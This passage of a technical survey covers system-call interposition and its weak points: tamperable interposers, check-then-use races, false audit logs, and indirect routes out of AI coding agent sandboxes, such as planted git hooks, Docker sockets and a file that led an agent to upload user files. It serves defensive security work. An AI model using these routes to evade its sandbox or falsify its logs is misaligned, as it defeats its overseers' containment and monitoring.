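An interposer also has to be tamper-proof, which is difficult for one loaded as a library because the program can write to the interposer's data as easily as to its own. With Syscall User Dispatch, the critical data can be a single byte that the kernel reads at each system call to decide whether to stop the call. The byte is in the process's ordinary memory so that the process can change it quickly. The Linux kernel documentation says that a malicious program can find and change the byte, and warns that the facility "should not be seen as a security mechanism". Its developers made it for programs such as Wine, which runs Windows software on Linux.

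Hiding the interposer's own variables would not be enough to protect it. *Secpoline* (Sturm, Schelfhout and colleagues) lists what an interposer shares with the program when both use the same loader. The loader keeps records of which libraries are present and where their functions are, and each thread has a structure that locates its private variables. By altering these records or structures, a program can make the interposer call the wrong function or read its variables from the wrong place, without changing the interposer's code.

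zpoline and lazypoline load their checking code into a separate namespace, which gives it its own copies of the libraries. The loader's records and the environment remain shared. Sturm and colleagues consider it brittle to find and isolate every shared item, because the items differ between library versions. They conclude that a monitor loaded as a shared library cannot provide strong isolation from a hostile program.

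The developers of the rewriting tools did not claim that their interposers could contain a program. Yasukata and colleagues state that zpoline does not itself improve security, and they used it mainly to move existing programs onto a faster network system. Jacobs and colleagues offer no guarantee against an attacker who targets the interposer. The problem arises when someone uses these tools for containment. With an AI agent, the program sharing memory with the interposer may be one that the agent has just written and nobody has reviewed.

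### K23 and the tracer at startup

Gómez Moreno and colleagues built a tool called K23 to fix all five pitfalls. It uses a tracer only while a program is starting, to limit the overhead.

Before deployment, the developer runs the program on harmless inputs while K23 records where its system calls come from. It finds only 7 places for a utility that prints the current directory and 92 for the database Redis. K23 rewrites only these places, which avoids the mistakes of a general search. It does this once, at startup, so it never changes code that other threads are running.

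During the real run, a tracer intercepts the program's system calls from the first instruction, including those made before K23's library loads. The tracer also makes requests such as reading the clock go through the kernel, and it restores the library's name to the environment if it is missing. Once the library has loaded and taken over, the tracer detaches. Syscall User Dispatch catches calls from any place that the trial runs missed, and K23 stops the program if it tries to turn dispatch off. Before the program starts another program, the library brings the tracer back and these steps repeat.

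In a stress test of a single system call, the call took 1.28 to 1.39 times as long with K23's variants as it did unmonitored, and 15.3 times as long with Syscall User Dispatch alone. Across tests of two web servers and two databases, performance averaged 97.9 to 98.6 percent of normal with K23 and 56.7 percent with Syscall User Dispatch alone.

These programs run for a long time, so the tracer's work at startup adds little to their total running time. Gómez Moreno and colleagues note that programs that run very briefly are an exception. Many of the commands an agent runs finish very quickly, and programs it has just written will not have had a trial run, so more of their calls would take the slow route through dispatch. K23 would probably slow an agent more than it slows a web server, although nobody appears to have measured this.

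K23's threat model excludes attacks on the interposer's internal state, including the byte that controls dispatch. Gómez Moreno and colleagues assume that the developer will protect it with another mechanism, such as memory keys. This is a large assumption for containment, because the fallback that catches missed calls depends on that byte. K23 therefore repairs invocation only when something else stops the program from changing the byte and letting calls escape again.

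### Secpoline and memory keys

Some processors have memory keys, which can provide the missing protection. *Making `syscall´ a Privilege not a Right* (Yang, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2024) describes how they work. The kernel marks each page of memory with one of 16 keys. A processor register holds two bits for each key, one that forbids all access to data on pages with that key and one that forbids only writing. The interposer can change this register to open its own memory when it starts work and to close it before returning to the program. Changing the register is much quicker than switching to another process.

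But the instruction that changes the register needs no special privilege, so the contained program could run it too. The program could also make a system call that has the kernel read or write the interposer's memory. Keys are therefore useful only with further controls on which instructions and system calls the program may use.

Yang and colleagues built nexpoline, which combines the keys with a kernel filter. In one version, the byte that controls Syscall User Dispatch sits in memory that the program can read but not change. Only nexpoline's entry code can make that memory writable and set the byte to allow a call. The program still contains system-call instructions, but the kernel stops any call that did not come through the interposer.

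Secpoline, by Sturm and colleagues, aims to protect larger and more complicated monitors. Its threat model is an attacker who can make the program run any code and read or write any memory the program can reach. Its loader loads the monitor before the program and gives each its own dynamic loader and libraries. The monitor is already intercepting calls when the program's libraries start to load, so Secpoline doesn't need a tracer to cover this stage.

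To stop the program from changing its own access rights, Secpoline initially marks code pages as non-executable. When the program tries to run code on such a page, the processor raises a fault and the monitor searches the page for instructions that could change the key register. The monitor sets hardware breakpoints that stop the processor before it executes those instructions, then allows the page to run. To prevent tampering through the kernel, the monitor allows access only to the program's own memory while the kernel carries out one of the program's calls, so a call that points to the monitor's memory fails.

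Sturm and colleagues collected the known attacks on monitors protected by memory keys and wrote working tests for most of them. Secpoline blocked every attack they tested. They argued from its design that it would also block the rest.

They also measured how much Secpoline slowed down three programs, and compared it with nexpoline:

| Program | Secpoline | nexpoline |
|---|---|---|
| zip, compressing the Linux source code | 1.88% | 3.12% |
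| SQLite database benchmark | 8.8% | 12.97% |
| curl, downloading a 1 GB file | 25.86% | 33.67% |

curl is the worst case because it made more than 196,000 system calls just to install signal handlers, the functions that respond to interruptions. An older design, Cerberus, sends only the dangerous calls to a separate tracer. This cost almost nothing on the web server lighttpd, but often halved the throughput of Apache, which made frequent memory requests that Cerberus had to check.

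Sturm and colleagues assume that the kernel, the hardware and Secpoline itself have no bugs, and that any code a developer adds to the monitor has no exploitable bugs. They exclude attacks that infer secrets from the processor's behavior and attacks that only stop the program from working. Secpoline also has to forbid or restrict some system calls that could undermine the keys. This may break legitimate programs, although they did not see this in their tests.

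The assumption about added code is hard to meet. Secpoline has about 5,800 lines, which a determined reviewer could read. But its main advantage over nexpoline is that it can run large existing programs inside the monitor, and one demonstration loaded ProxySQL, a database tool with more than two million lines of code. Nobody can verify a monitor of that size in the way Anderson required. The memory keys reduce the danger from bugs in the monitor, because it cannot access the program's memory by default and has to enable access each time. A developer who wants containment would still do better to keep the monitor small.

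### How much of the repair is in user space

K23 and Secpoline both run on an unmodified kernel, and the code that decides whether to allow a request stays in user space. The repairs that make this code hard to avoid or alter depend on something else:

| Fault | Repair | What the repair depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A child process does not load the interposer | K23's tracer restores the setting | Kernel tracing |
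| The program makes calls before the library loads | K23's tracer watches from the first instruction | Kernel tracing |
| Rewriting misses an instruction | The system call traps | Syscall User Dispatch in the kernel |
| The program overwrites the monitor's memory | The monitor's pages have their own keys | Processor |
| The program changes its own access rights | Breakpoints stop the instruction | Processor, with breakpoints set through the kernel |

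Secpoline's loader is an exception because it loads the monitor before the program without a tracer, but memory protection keys must then protect the monitor.

With these repairs, developers can still write policy in user-space interposition, but the kernel and the processor provide the containment that an interposer loaded into the process could not provide alone. This can suit developers who need complicated rules at high speed. Those who only need to forbid certain system calls can more simply use seccomp, the kernel's own filter, which the kernel documentation recommends for sandboxing. *SysComb* (Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues, 2026) notes that every child process inherits a seccomp filter and that a process can tighten the filter but never relax it, so starting a child with an empty environment does not remove the filter. However, the filter cannot read file names, so it cannot enforce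 rules about particular files.

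## Races between the check and the action

An interposer that catches every call and runs where the program cannot reach it can still approve the wrong action. It decides based on information such as a file name or the type of a network connection, and the kernel then acts on its own version of that information. If the two versions differ, the kernel may do something the interposer did not approve.

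### A record that went stale

The simplest case needs no precise timing. Suppose a policy lets a web server receive connections on port 80 over TCP, but lets it use UDP, a simpler protocol, only for outgoing requests. When the server asks to attach a socket (its end of a network connection) to port 80, the request contains a descriptor number and an address but not the protocol. Janus therefore recorded the protocol when a program created a socket, and looked up that record later.

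However, a program can make a descriptor number refer to something else, and the Janus programmers had overlooked one of the system calls that do this. After such a call, Janus could still list a number as a TCP socket when it now referred to a UDP socket, and so approve a request that the policy forbade. The mistake went unnoticed through several years of review. Garfinkel explains that keeping a record had seemed attractive because it required no change to the kernel and saved a system call at each check.

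The programmers could have tracked every call that copies or reassigns a descriptor. They decided it was more robust to read the socket's type from the kernel whenever Janus needed it, through an interface they had at first missed. Garfinkel advises other developers to avoid copying kernel state and to write policies that depend on as little state as possible.

The kernel's answer is correct when the check is made, but it can become wrong before the kernel acts. This is a race, also called a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) uses the same term for a different problem, in which an agent examines a file or web page that then changes before the agent acts on what it saw. In a race against an interposer, the interposer has the outdated information.

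### Two readings of one argument

Some system call arguments, such as descriptor numbers, cannot change after the check because the program passes them in processor registers. The kernel saves the registers on entry, and both the wrapper and the kernel use that saved copy. Other processes can alter the copy only through a debugging interface.

For a file name, the register holds only a pointer, the memory address where the name begins. The kernel code for that call copies the name from the program's memory immediately before using it. A wrapper that runs earlier has to make its own copy, so the wrapper and the kernel read the same memory at different times. They can get different names if something writes to that memory in between.

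A program with a single thread and no shared memory can't change a system call's arguments after the check, because the kernel has stopped it in the middle of the call. But the threads of one process share all its memory, separate processes can arrange to share some, and debugging interfaces let one process write to another's memory. Wrapper designers had assumed that system calls were atomic, meaning that nothing could change partway through one. Watson calls this assumption false in *USENIX WOOT07, Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007), a post about his experiments on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper.

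Pointers are common in the system calls that matter most for containment. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) found that 282 of the 407 system calls in Linux 6.14, or 69 percent, take at least one pointer to the program's memory. Of these, 96 take a pointer that concerns files, and 8 take one that leads to a network address.

Seccomp filters avoid races between the check and the action because they cannot follow pointers, which also prevents them from reading file names. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* presents this protection as an advantage over other interposition systems, whose users often fall victim to such races.

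### Five kinds of race

Garfinkel describes five kinds of race, which differ in what changes between the check and the use:

| Race | What the request contains | What changes after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic link | A path that passes through a link | Where the link leads |
| Relative path | A path that goes up from the working directory | The working directory's place in the file system |
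| Argument | A pointer to a file name or network address | The text or address stored there |
| Shared working directory | A relative path | Which directory the threads use as their working directory |
| Shared descriptors | A descriptor number | What the number refers to |

The least obvious race involves relative paths. Where a path that goes up two levels and then down into another directory leads depends on how deep the working directory is. If another process moves that directory after Janus has resolved the path, the kernel follows the path from the new position and may end up outside the permitted area. Garfinkel found that researchers had paid little attention to this race, although it did not seem unique to interposition.

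Watson divides these races into two groups. In a syntactic race, the value changes, as when a different file name replaces the one that the wrapper read. In a semantic race, the value stays the same but its meaning changes. Only the argument race in the table is syntactic. The distinction affects the choice of repair, because protecting the text of a path does not stop its links and directories from changing.

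Argument races and shared descriptors made multithreaded programs so difficult to handle that Janus did not support them. Garfinkel knew of no user-level sandbox that had solved the problem. The restriction was tolerable in 2003, when relatively few Linux programs used threads, but today it would exclude much ordinary software. Excluding threads also doesn't prevent link races, because a second process in the sandbox, or an unrelated one outside it, can change a link in the file system they share.

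### Three policies that failed to stop link races

The Janus group tried to prevent link races by forbidding the operations that make them possible. Their attempts show how hard it is to restrict a complex interface. Garfinkel presents three policies, each with an argument for why it should work.

The first policy prevented a program from creating links to files it wasn't free to access, so that switching between its links would do no harm. But the policy didn't cover links created by other processes or any that already existed, and the program could rename one of these to put it at the path needed for the race.

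The second policy therefore forbade creating and renaming links, but not renaming directories. A path to a link includes the directories above it, so replacing one of those directories can make the same path reach a different link. This policy would fail even if Janus checked every reachable link at startup and found them all safe.

The third policy refused any access through a link. Janus checked whether the requested name was a link. Because the name could become a link after the check, Janus also added an option to the request that told the kernel not to open a link. That option applies only to the last item in a path, but any directory before it can also be a link.

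All three policies restricted operations that the programmers associated with links. The programmers needed to guarantee that a name would lead to the same file at the check and at the opening, which many other operations can affect. The policies also became more disruptive to legitimate programs, and the last one broke any program that used a link for an ordinary purpose. Garfinkel concluded that forbidding operations did not seem to be a general solution.

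A programmer can avoid this race when opening a file by following the path one item at a time, always starting from a directory that no other process can switch. Garfinkel considered forcing contained programs to open files this way, or having a trusted process open files for them. Both change how the program gets access, so the sandbox no longer has to anticipate every way of moving a name.

Path races remain common in software written by specialists. *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU* (Naeem and Henry, 2026) studied them mainly in container runtimes, the programs that set up isolated environments called containers. A runtime often checks a path and then passes the same path to the kernel, which resolves it again. Linux now has a file-opening call that can confine the whole path to a given directory, but the traditional call for attaching a file system has no such option.

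Developers of the runtime runc repaired a race of this kind in 2021, but the repair introduced another flaw that they had to fix later. Naeem and Henry also found incomplete repairs in chrony, which keeps a computer's clock accurate, and in the package manager rpm. In both programs, the repaired code still looked up some paths by name. Debian's records listed its rpm package as fixed although it contained the incomplete repair.

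### Watson's experiments

In 2007, races against wrappers were known but little explored, and a developer could reasonably hope they were too hard to win in practice. Watson tested the Generic Software Wrappers Toolkit (GSWTK) and CerbNG on FreeBSD, and Systrace on NetBSD and OpenBSD. He focused on syntactic races because they do not depend on the internals of a particular kernel or wrapper.

The window of a race is the time between the two readings. Watson measured it in processor cycles on a 3.2 GHz Intel Xeon, which completes 3,200 cycles in a microsecond, or millionth of a second:

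| System | Window in cycles | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|
| GSWTK | Often 5,000 to 15,000 | 1.6 to 4.7 microseconds |
| Systrace | Over 100,000 | Over 31 microseconds |
| sudo's monitor mode, built on Systrace | Over 430,000 | Over 134 microseconds |

Systrace had a longer window between the check and the action than GSWTK because it passed each decision to a policy process in user space, while GSWTK decided inside the kernel. Deciding in the kernel made the window about ten times shorter, but made no measurable difference to the effort an attack required. Watson reports that attacks succeeded 100 percent of the time across the systems.

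A window of a few microseconds gave no protection because a processor can run thousands of instructions in that time, and replacing a file name in memory takes very few. On a machine with several processors, a second thread can replace the name while the wrapper is still working. The attacking program can time the change because it also makes the call. Watson also succeeded on machines with one processor, where the second thread can run only while the kernel has paused the first.

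Path races can be harder to win. For the 2021 flaw in runc, Naeem and Henry measured a median window of at most 28 microseconds, and the attack succeeded in 603 of 2,000 unaided runs (about 30 percent). If the runs were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 97 percent of the time. For an older race between checking and opening a file, they cite success rates on four systems from less than one in a million to 12 percent. A narrow window can make a single attempt very unlikely to succeed, but a developer has no good way to know the rate on someone else's machine.

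Low success rates also make repairs difficult to test, because a vulnerable program looks the same as a repaired one when the attacker loses the race. Naeem and Henry tried two checkers that used only the outcome. In 800 trials where the attacker's change did not take effect in time, the checkers classified a version with the runc flaw as fixed. This supports Anderson's warning that a failed attack is not evidence of security.

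Watson tested some of GSWTK's wrappers and inspected the code of the rest. Of the 23 available for Unix or for all platforms, 16 had at least one vulnerability. The safe ones included a wrapper that counted system calls by number and another that refused all privileged operations based on the kernel's own record of the process's rights. Neither needed to read the program's memory. The vulnerable wrappers made decisions about file names, network addresses and commands, the subjects of most containment policies.

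Sysjail is a set of rules for Systrace that its developers intended to contain processes with full administrative rights. One rule confined these processes to an assigned network address. Watson changed the requested address after Sysjail had approved it but before the kernel read it, so the process could use an address outside its jail.

### False logs and altered replacements

Races can also defeat wrappers that record or change requests instead of refusing them. Watson named both variants and knew of no earlier research on either.

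In a time-of-audit to time-of-use race, the wrapper logs one action and the kernel performs another. The monitor mode in a prerelease version of sudo was supposed to log the commands that users ran through sudo. Watson made it log false command lines, which hid everything he did afterwards. Logging after the call doesn't solve the problem, because the arguments in the program's memory may change after the kernel uses them and before the wrapper reads them.

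These races still affect tools that trace system calls as they enter the kernel. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* describes a program that opens a suspicious file while the trace records a harmless name. A false entry like this can be worse than a missing one, because a missing entry may prompt someone to investigate. Security checks deeper in the kernel are more resistant, because they run after the kernel has copied the arguments. Anyone who supervises an AI agent through a log of its system calls needs to know whether the arguments were logged before or after the kernel copied them.

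In a time-of-replacement to time-of-use race, the wrapper replaces the program's argument with a safe one, and the program changes the argument again before the kernel reads it. One GSWTK wrapper presented programs with an artificial file system by replacing the paths they requested. A program that won the race could reach the real path. Another wrapper encrypted certain files as programs wrote them, and a successful race put unencrypted data on the disk.

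### Repairs and their limits

The most direct way to prevent an argument race is to have the wrapper and the kernel read the same protected copy of the arguments. The rebuilt Janus did this with its kernel module, mod_janus. When mod_janus intercepted a call, it used a table to find which arguments were in the program's memory, copied them into a kernel buffer reserved for that thread, and redirected the call's pointers to the buffer. The janus process then read the arguments from that buffer. No thread of the contained program could write to it, so Garfinkel considered this method easy to verify.

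The copying code made up about a quarter of mod_janus and added a risk. The kernel normally refuses to take a program's arguments from kernel memory, so mod_janus had to suspend that rule for each call whose arguments it copied. If mod_janus failed to redirect a pointer, the program might be able to use that pointer to access kernel memory.

Earlier versions of Janus copied the arguments into a read-only area of the program's own memory. This took less kernel code, but Janus had to supervise every call that could change the area's permissions or location. Systrace also copied arguments into a reserved area of the process's memory. Watson found that this did not protect against threads, which share that area, and that on OpenBSD a program could replace the area with memory shared with another process.

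CerbNG left the arguments where they were and made the surrounding page of memory read-only during the call. But programs often keep unrelated data on the same page, so a harmless program could fail when another of its threads tried to write there. The protection also had to cover every other address that mapped to the same memory, and any file connected to it. Watson found several mistakes in how CerbNG did this.

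SLIC, an interposition system from the 1990s, copied each argument into a kernel cache that both the wrapper and the kernel read. This avoided the problem with shared pages, but replacing the kernel's copying routines and storing every argument slowed the system considerably. None of the protected systems that Watson examined correctly handled calls that both read and write the same argument.

Lee Badger, one of GSWTK's developers, suggested checking after the call instead and taking remedial action if something had changed. Watson doubted that this would work in general because some calls have effects that are hard to reverse. By the time a wrapper detects a wrong connection or deletion, the other machine has received the connection or the file is gone. The later check can also have a race.

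Even a perfect protected copy of the arguments prevents only syntactic races, because another process can still change a link after the wrapper approves the path. Watson concludes in the Light Blue Touchpaper post that system call wrappers "are a bad idea" unless developers rewrite the operating system to pass each request as a complete message. The wrapper and the kernel would then use the same arguments, but semantic races, such as the changed link, would remain.

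According to the same post, the affected vendors had at least six months' notice of the vulnerabilities, and some had many years. That suggests the vulnerabilities persisted because they were hard to fix within the existing designs, though neglect could also explain it.

Researchers have kept looking for a filter that can safely examine the data a pointer refers to. *Programmable System Call Security with eBPF* (2023) calls this ability long desired. *Domain Page-Table Isolation* (2021) presents a kernel-based design that can filter pointer arguments without the race and aims to keep seccomp's speed in typical use. It also notes that handing the call to another process for inspection slows the call and can leave the same race open.

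### Seccomp user notification

Linux's seccomp user notification passes system calls to a supervisor process, which can either let the kernel continue with the original call or handle the request itself and supply the result. If the supervisor lets the call continue, the kernel rereads the memory its pointer arguments refer to, which another thread may have changed while the call was waiting.

Because of this race, the Linux manual warns against using the mechanism to implement security policy. A supervisor should let a call continue only if the kernel or another security mechanism would block it should its arguments be changed to unsafe ones after approval.

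The Linux kernel documentation advises a supervisor to copy all the arguments into its own memory before making a decision. This keeps the arguments from changing during the decision, but the kernel can still reread the originals afterwards. The copy provides protection only if the supervisor also uses it to carry out the operation. Since Linux 5.9, a supervisor can do this for requests to open a file by opening the file itself and inserting the descriptor into the contained process.

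A supervisor that performs the call on the program's behalf must also take care. A signal can interrupt the suspended call, after which the program resumes and may reuse the memory that held the file name. If the supervisor reads the name then, it gets unrelated data. The process may also end, and a new one may receive its process ID. The manual requires the supervisor to check, after each read and before using the data, that the call is still waiting. It also warns that writing to the contained program's memory is never safe, so the supervisor cannot safely replace an argument there.

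### How current tools handle the race

syd, a Linux sandbox, relies heavily on user notification but avoids continuing a call where it can. Exherbo's *Overview of sandboxing with Syd*, the tool's manual, explains how it treats different requests:

| Request | How syd handles it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Most file operations | syd performs the operation from its own copy of the arguments | No argument race |
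| Start a program | The kernel continues, then syd checks which program it loaded | syd has to kill the process if the program is forbidden |
| Change the working directory | The kernel continues, then syd checks the new directory | syd has to kill the process if the directory is forbidden |
| Get a limited handle to a file, without permission to read it | syd opens the file for reading and passes on the descriptor | The program receives more access than it requested |
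| Load code from a file into memory | syd checks the file before and after loading | The contents of an allowed file can change |
| Run a script | syd checks the script and its interpreter | The interpreter can change before the kernel starts it |

syd uses the kind of later check that Badger proposed for starting programs and changing directories. Watson's objection is weaker here because syd can intervene before the action has any effect outside the process. The kernel stops the process after loading a new program but before running it, and changing the working directory does not alter any file. This check would be much less useful for deletions, which syd performs itself.

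syd also blocks the debugging calls that would let one contained process write to another's memory, although threads still share theirs. For scripts, it uses a facility in Linux 6.14 and later that lets an interpreter check the file it has already opened. This closes the gap only for interpreters that support the facility. Rules enforced by Landlock, a Linux facility that restricts file access from inside the kernel, are not affected by the race over starting programs, and syd can apply them as a second layer.

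*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a newer sandbox that gives its supervisor fewer decisions to make. It is for code that AI agents run, and is designed on the assumption that an attacker may have influenced this code. Sandlock leaves decisions about file paths to Landlock, so its supervisor never has to approve a path that could change afterwards. When a network connection needs closer inspection, the supervisor copies the address once, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection. If neither the kernel's rules nor the supervisor can enforce a policy without a race, Sandlock refuses the operation.

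Sandlock can pass a program's launch arguments to a developer's own code, which can use them to detect, for example, that an agent has finished installing packages and begun running tests. That code can then withdraw network access. Because hostile code can evade a rule about a program's name, Wang and Zheng use the name only as a cue to tighten restrictions that Landlock, seccomp and the network rules then enforce.

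## Indirect routes through other programs and files

Another program can perform a forbidden action on the contained program's behalf, so a policy can fail even when the interposer catches every request, is protected from tampering by the contained program, and checks exactly the arguments the kernel will use. Garfinkel distinguishes direct paths to a resource, such as the system call that opens a file, from indirect paths, which developers of interposition tools often overlook. Each request along an indirect path may be harmless by itself, so a check that judges requests one at a time can let it through.

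### Indirect routes around Janus

Two of the routes Garfinkel describes let a program create a file without opening one. When a program crashes, the kernel can save its memory to a file for debugging, so a program barred from opening files can still create one by crashing. A program can also create a Unix domain socket, a connection point for programs on the same machine, which has a name in the file system. Programs cannot open the socket like an ordinary file, but they can use it as a lock file, whose existence indicates that something is in use.

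Sockets also allow descriptor passing, in which one process opens a file or network connection and hands the open descriptor to another. The receiving process never opens the file or connection itself, so an interposer that watches only the opening calls misses the transfer. This undermines the first Janus's reason for leaving reads and writes unchecked.

The remaining route is through helper services, background programs that do work for other programs. Garfinkel calls them "unhelpful processes" and gives the example of a Linux service that looks up user accounts and groups. A user who lets a contained program connect to this service may unwittingly give the program access to sensitive parts of the system. A contained program that can create sockets in the service's directory could also pose as the service and give other programs false account information.

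The interposer and the kernel may both work as designed in all these cases. The developer has to know every way a process can reach a resource, alone or together with other processes, and Garfinkel considers this one of the main difficulties with an interface as complex as Unix's.

### Two processes and the confinement problem

Garfinkel uses an example of two contained processes to show the danger of processes acting in concert. One can read sensitive data but cannot access the outside network, and the other can access the network but cannot read the data. If both can use sockets in a shared directory, the first can pass the data to the second, which sends it off the machine even though each process has followed its own policy. Forbidding sockets would not prevent this, because the processes could use shared memory or another interface instead. Garfinkel writes that, in the limit, this runs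 into the confinement problem.

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes the problem facing a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The customer has evidence if the program gives wrong results, but generally sees no sign if it leaks the data to the program's owner. Lampson wanted a way to run any program so that it could not leak data, even if confinement stopped it from working.

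The simplest rule is total isolation, under which a confined program may not call any other program. Lampson rejected it as impractical because it also forbids calls to the operating system. Even innocuous system calls can leak information, however. Suppose the system refuses to let one program write to a file while another is reading it. A confined program with permission only to read the file can then signal an outside partner by opening and closing it while the partner checks whether the file is free.

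Lampson's more practical second rule, transitivity, requires any program that a confined program calls to be either confined or trusted. A program is trusted if the customer believes it will neither leak the data nor help a confined program leak it. Many helper services contain no malicious code but still fail this test, because they were never confined and they help any program that connects.

The operating system has to be trusted, so it must block every channel through which a confined program could use it to leak. Lampson sorted these channels into three groups:

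| Channel | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | A file that the program writes and its owner reads later | Find every kind of storage the system provides and control access to it |
| Legitimate | The bill for running the program, which its owner has to see | Let the customer determine what the bill contains |
| Covert | The program's effect on the speed of the machine | Hold the program to a pattern of use that the customer specifies, or limit how fast information can leak |

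Lampson did not expect there to be a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that a system could close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert channels seemed to reduce performance unreasonably.

Lampson was concerned with secrecy, but containment also covers changes to files and systems, and transitivity applies to those changes too. If a program outside the sandbox will delete a file at a contained program's request, someone has to confine that program or make sure it refuses the request.

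### Services that act for an agent

A developer's machine runs many services of this kind. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) presents seven findings from the company Pillar Security about the coding agents Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. One finding, which affected all but Antigravity, involved Docker, a common tool for running software in containers. Docker relies on a background service with extensive rights over the machine. Sandboxed agents could reach that service and use it to do things their sandboxes forbade. The report lists the issue as fixed.

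The general fix is to deny the contained process access to such services, but developers often need them. Anthropic warns that letting Claude Code's sandboxed commands use Docker's socket effectively gives them access to the host. Docker's own commands don't work inside the sandbox, so Anthropic suggests exempting the ones a developer needs. An exempted command runs with the developer's full access, and it may take instructions from a project file that the agent can edit. On Linux, blocking local sockets requires an optional component, which the user may not have installed.

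This kind of route can lead out of a virtual machine, which runs a separate operating system. InfoQ (2026) describes a case involving Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that ran in a virtual machine with a list of permitted domains. A malicious file caused Claude to upload the user's files to an attacker's account through Anthropic's own file service. The request was allowed because the service's domain was on the list. Anthropic then added a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only the session token issued to that machine. The agent can still use the service, but no longer through someone else's account.

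Developers sometimes deliberately give a helper program more access than the agent has. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) examines this arrangement for a research program with some files that the agent must not see. The compiler may read those files, and the agent may receive the compiled code and error messages. Even if the compiler is trusted, the agent must not be able to edit the build recipe or choose the build options, because it can use either to make the build print a protected file.

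### Files that trusted tools run later

An agent can act through an outside program even if that program isn't running at the time. Coding agents write project files as part of their job, and other tools treat some of those files as instructions. Code editors run tasks defined in a project's settings, and the version-control program git runs hooks, which are scripts it starts at set points, such as before saving a change. If an agent writes one of these files inside its sandbox, the editor or git may later carry out the instructions outside the sandbox, with all the developer's permissions.

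Four of the findings by Cohen and colleagues were of this type:

| Product | Trusted tool outside the sandbox | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Python extension that ran an interpreter from the project | Fixed |
| Cursor | Git extension that followed settings in the project | Patched in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Hook runner that followed the project's agent settings | Patched in version 3.0.0 |
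| Antigravity | Editor feature that ran tasks from the project | Google accepted the report but judged the flaw difficult to exploit |

Earlier escapes followed the same pattern. Plaskett reviewed Claude Code, Cursor and Codex for the security company NCC Group in May 2026. He lists flaws in Claude Code and Cursor, since fixed, that let sandboxed code change settings or hooks that a process outside the sandbox would act on. In the agents he reviewed, hooks typically ran outside the sandbox but loaded only at startup, so a planted agent hook would not run until the next session. He also found that a flaw in one agent often appeared in another because their vendors had made similar design choices.

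Pillar sells a product that monitors these handoffs, so it has an interest in finding them important. A separate experiment reached a similar conclusion. In *Names Are Not Objects*, Commey (2026) ran 74 scripted attacks against several designs, including a command sandbox modeled on those of deployed agents and enforced by the macOS kernel. Eight of the attacks planted a file for a trusted tool. To see whether they worked, the test simulated a developer using the tool after the session. For tools that needed an interactive editor, it only checked that the harmful file was in place.

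An allowlist of tools and commands stopped 8 of the 74 attacks, and adding the sandbox raised this to 18. Neither design stopped any of the eight attacks that planted a file. The sandbox allowed these writes because the agent had permission to write inside the project. Commey did not run the commercial products, and some of them now protect files that the model sandbox did not.

Vendors have mostly responded by protecting particular files. Anthropic blocks sandboxed commands from changing git hooks, editor settings, shell startup files and Claude Code's own settings, even in directories where they can otherwise write. Users can't exempt individual paths, and the only way to remove the protection is to turn off file isolation altogether. Cursor protects a similar list of files. These lists are denylists, so they have to include every file that any tool on the machine might treat as code.

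A rule based on a directory's usual name can also miss its target, because Git and some editors identify a repository or a Python environment by what the directory contains. Commey's ZTAC system instead has rules for the files that make a directory executable, in any mixture of upper and lower case. In the experiment, it blocked three of the eight planted files and held the other five for a person to review, so those five remain harmless only if the reviewer refuses them. ZTAC also got in the way of some ordinary work, allowing 43 of 46 single operations but only 4 of 7 longer workflows to finish.

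No list of protected files can cover the project's own code. Zed, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, points out that an agent could put harmful instructions in a build script, which would run outside the sandbox when the developer built the project from an ordinary terminal. A vendor could forbid changes to build scripts, but the developer also runs the program itself, which the agent must be able to edit to do its job.

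### Agent tools outside the sandbox

The program outside the sandbox may also be part of the agent. Plaskett found that vendors typically sandbox the tool that runs shell commands, while other tools may have no sandbox. Anthropic says that Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files and fetching web pages run outside the sandbox, as do hooks and MCP servers (programs that give an agent extra tools). A sandbox rule that stops shell commands from reading a file doesn't stop Claude Code's own reading tool, and the list of permitted domains doesn't restrict its web-fetching tool. Both tools follow separate permission rules, so a user who sets up only the sandbox restricts only some of the agent's actions.

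The two sets of tools can also affect each other. Vendors have fixed a class of flaw in which a sandboxed command created a link to a file outside the project and an unsandboxed tool then wrote through the link. The command and the tool each followed their own rules, much like the two processes in Garfinkel's example.

New features can add exceptions. Claude Code had just gained dynamic workflows when Plaskett reviewed it. In these workflows, the model writes a script that calls the agent's tools. The scripts ran without an operating-system sandbox, and the main protection was a dialog asking the user to approve them.

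### Requests to leave the sandbox

All three agents in Plaskett's review also had a built-in way to act outside the sandbox. Vendors provide one because some legitimate tools don't work inside it.

When a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, the model can examine the failure and ask to rerun the command without the sandbox. According to Anthropic, the user's settings determine whether the user or a second model that classifies commands approves the retry. In the mode that bypasses permissions, no one has to approve it. An existing rule that allows the command also approves the retry without a prompt, even if the user wrote it to avoid interruptions and expected the sandbox to contain the command.

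Users can disable the retry, though commands they have exempted still run outside the sandbox. They also need to configure Claude Code to exit if the sandbox cannot start, because by default it runs the commands unsandboxed. Before version 2.1.285, a settings file supplied with a project could re-enable the retry after a user had disabled it.

Even when a user approves a request carefully, the file or directory it names can change before the agent uses it. In Zed's editor, an agent can ask for write access to a directory. Another process might replace that directory with a link after the user approves the request but before the sandbox starts, usually a gap of a few hundred microseconds. Zed detects the change and refuses to run the command. Commey found a related flaw in an early version of ZTAC, where an approval remained valid after the file it named had changed. The finished version ties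 each approval to the actual file, and the approval works only once and expires after ten minutes.

Some permissions are too dangerous to let an agent request. Zed's agent, for example, cannot request write access to git's own directory, because it could install hooks there that would run outside the sandbox. Users, who might not know what such access allows, therefore don't have to decide whether to grant it.

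### What a stronger wall leaves open

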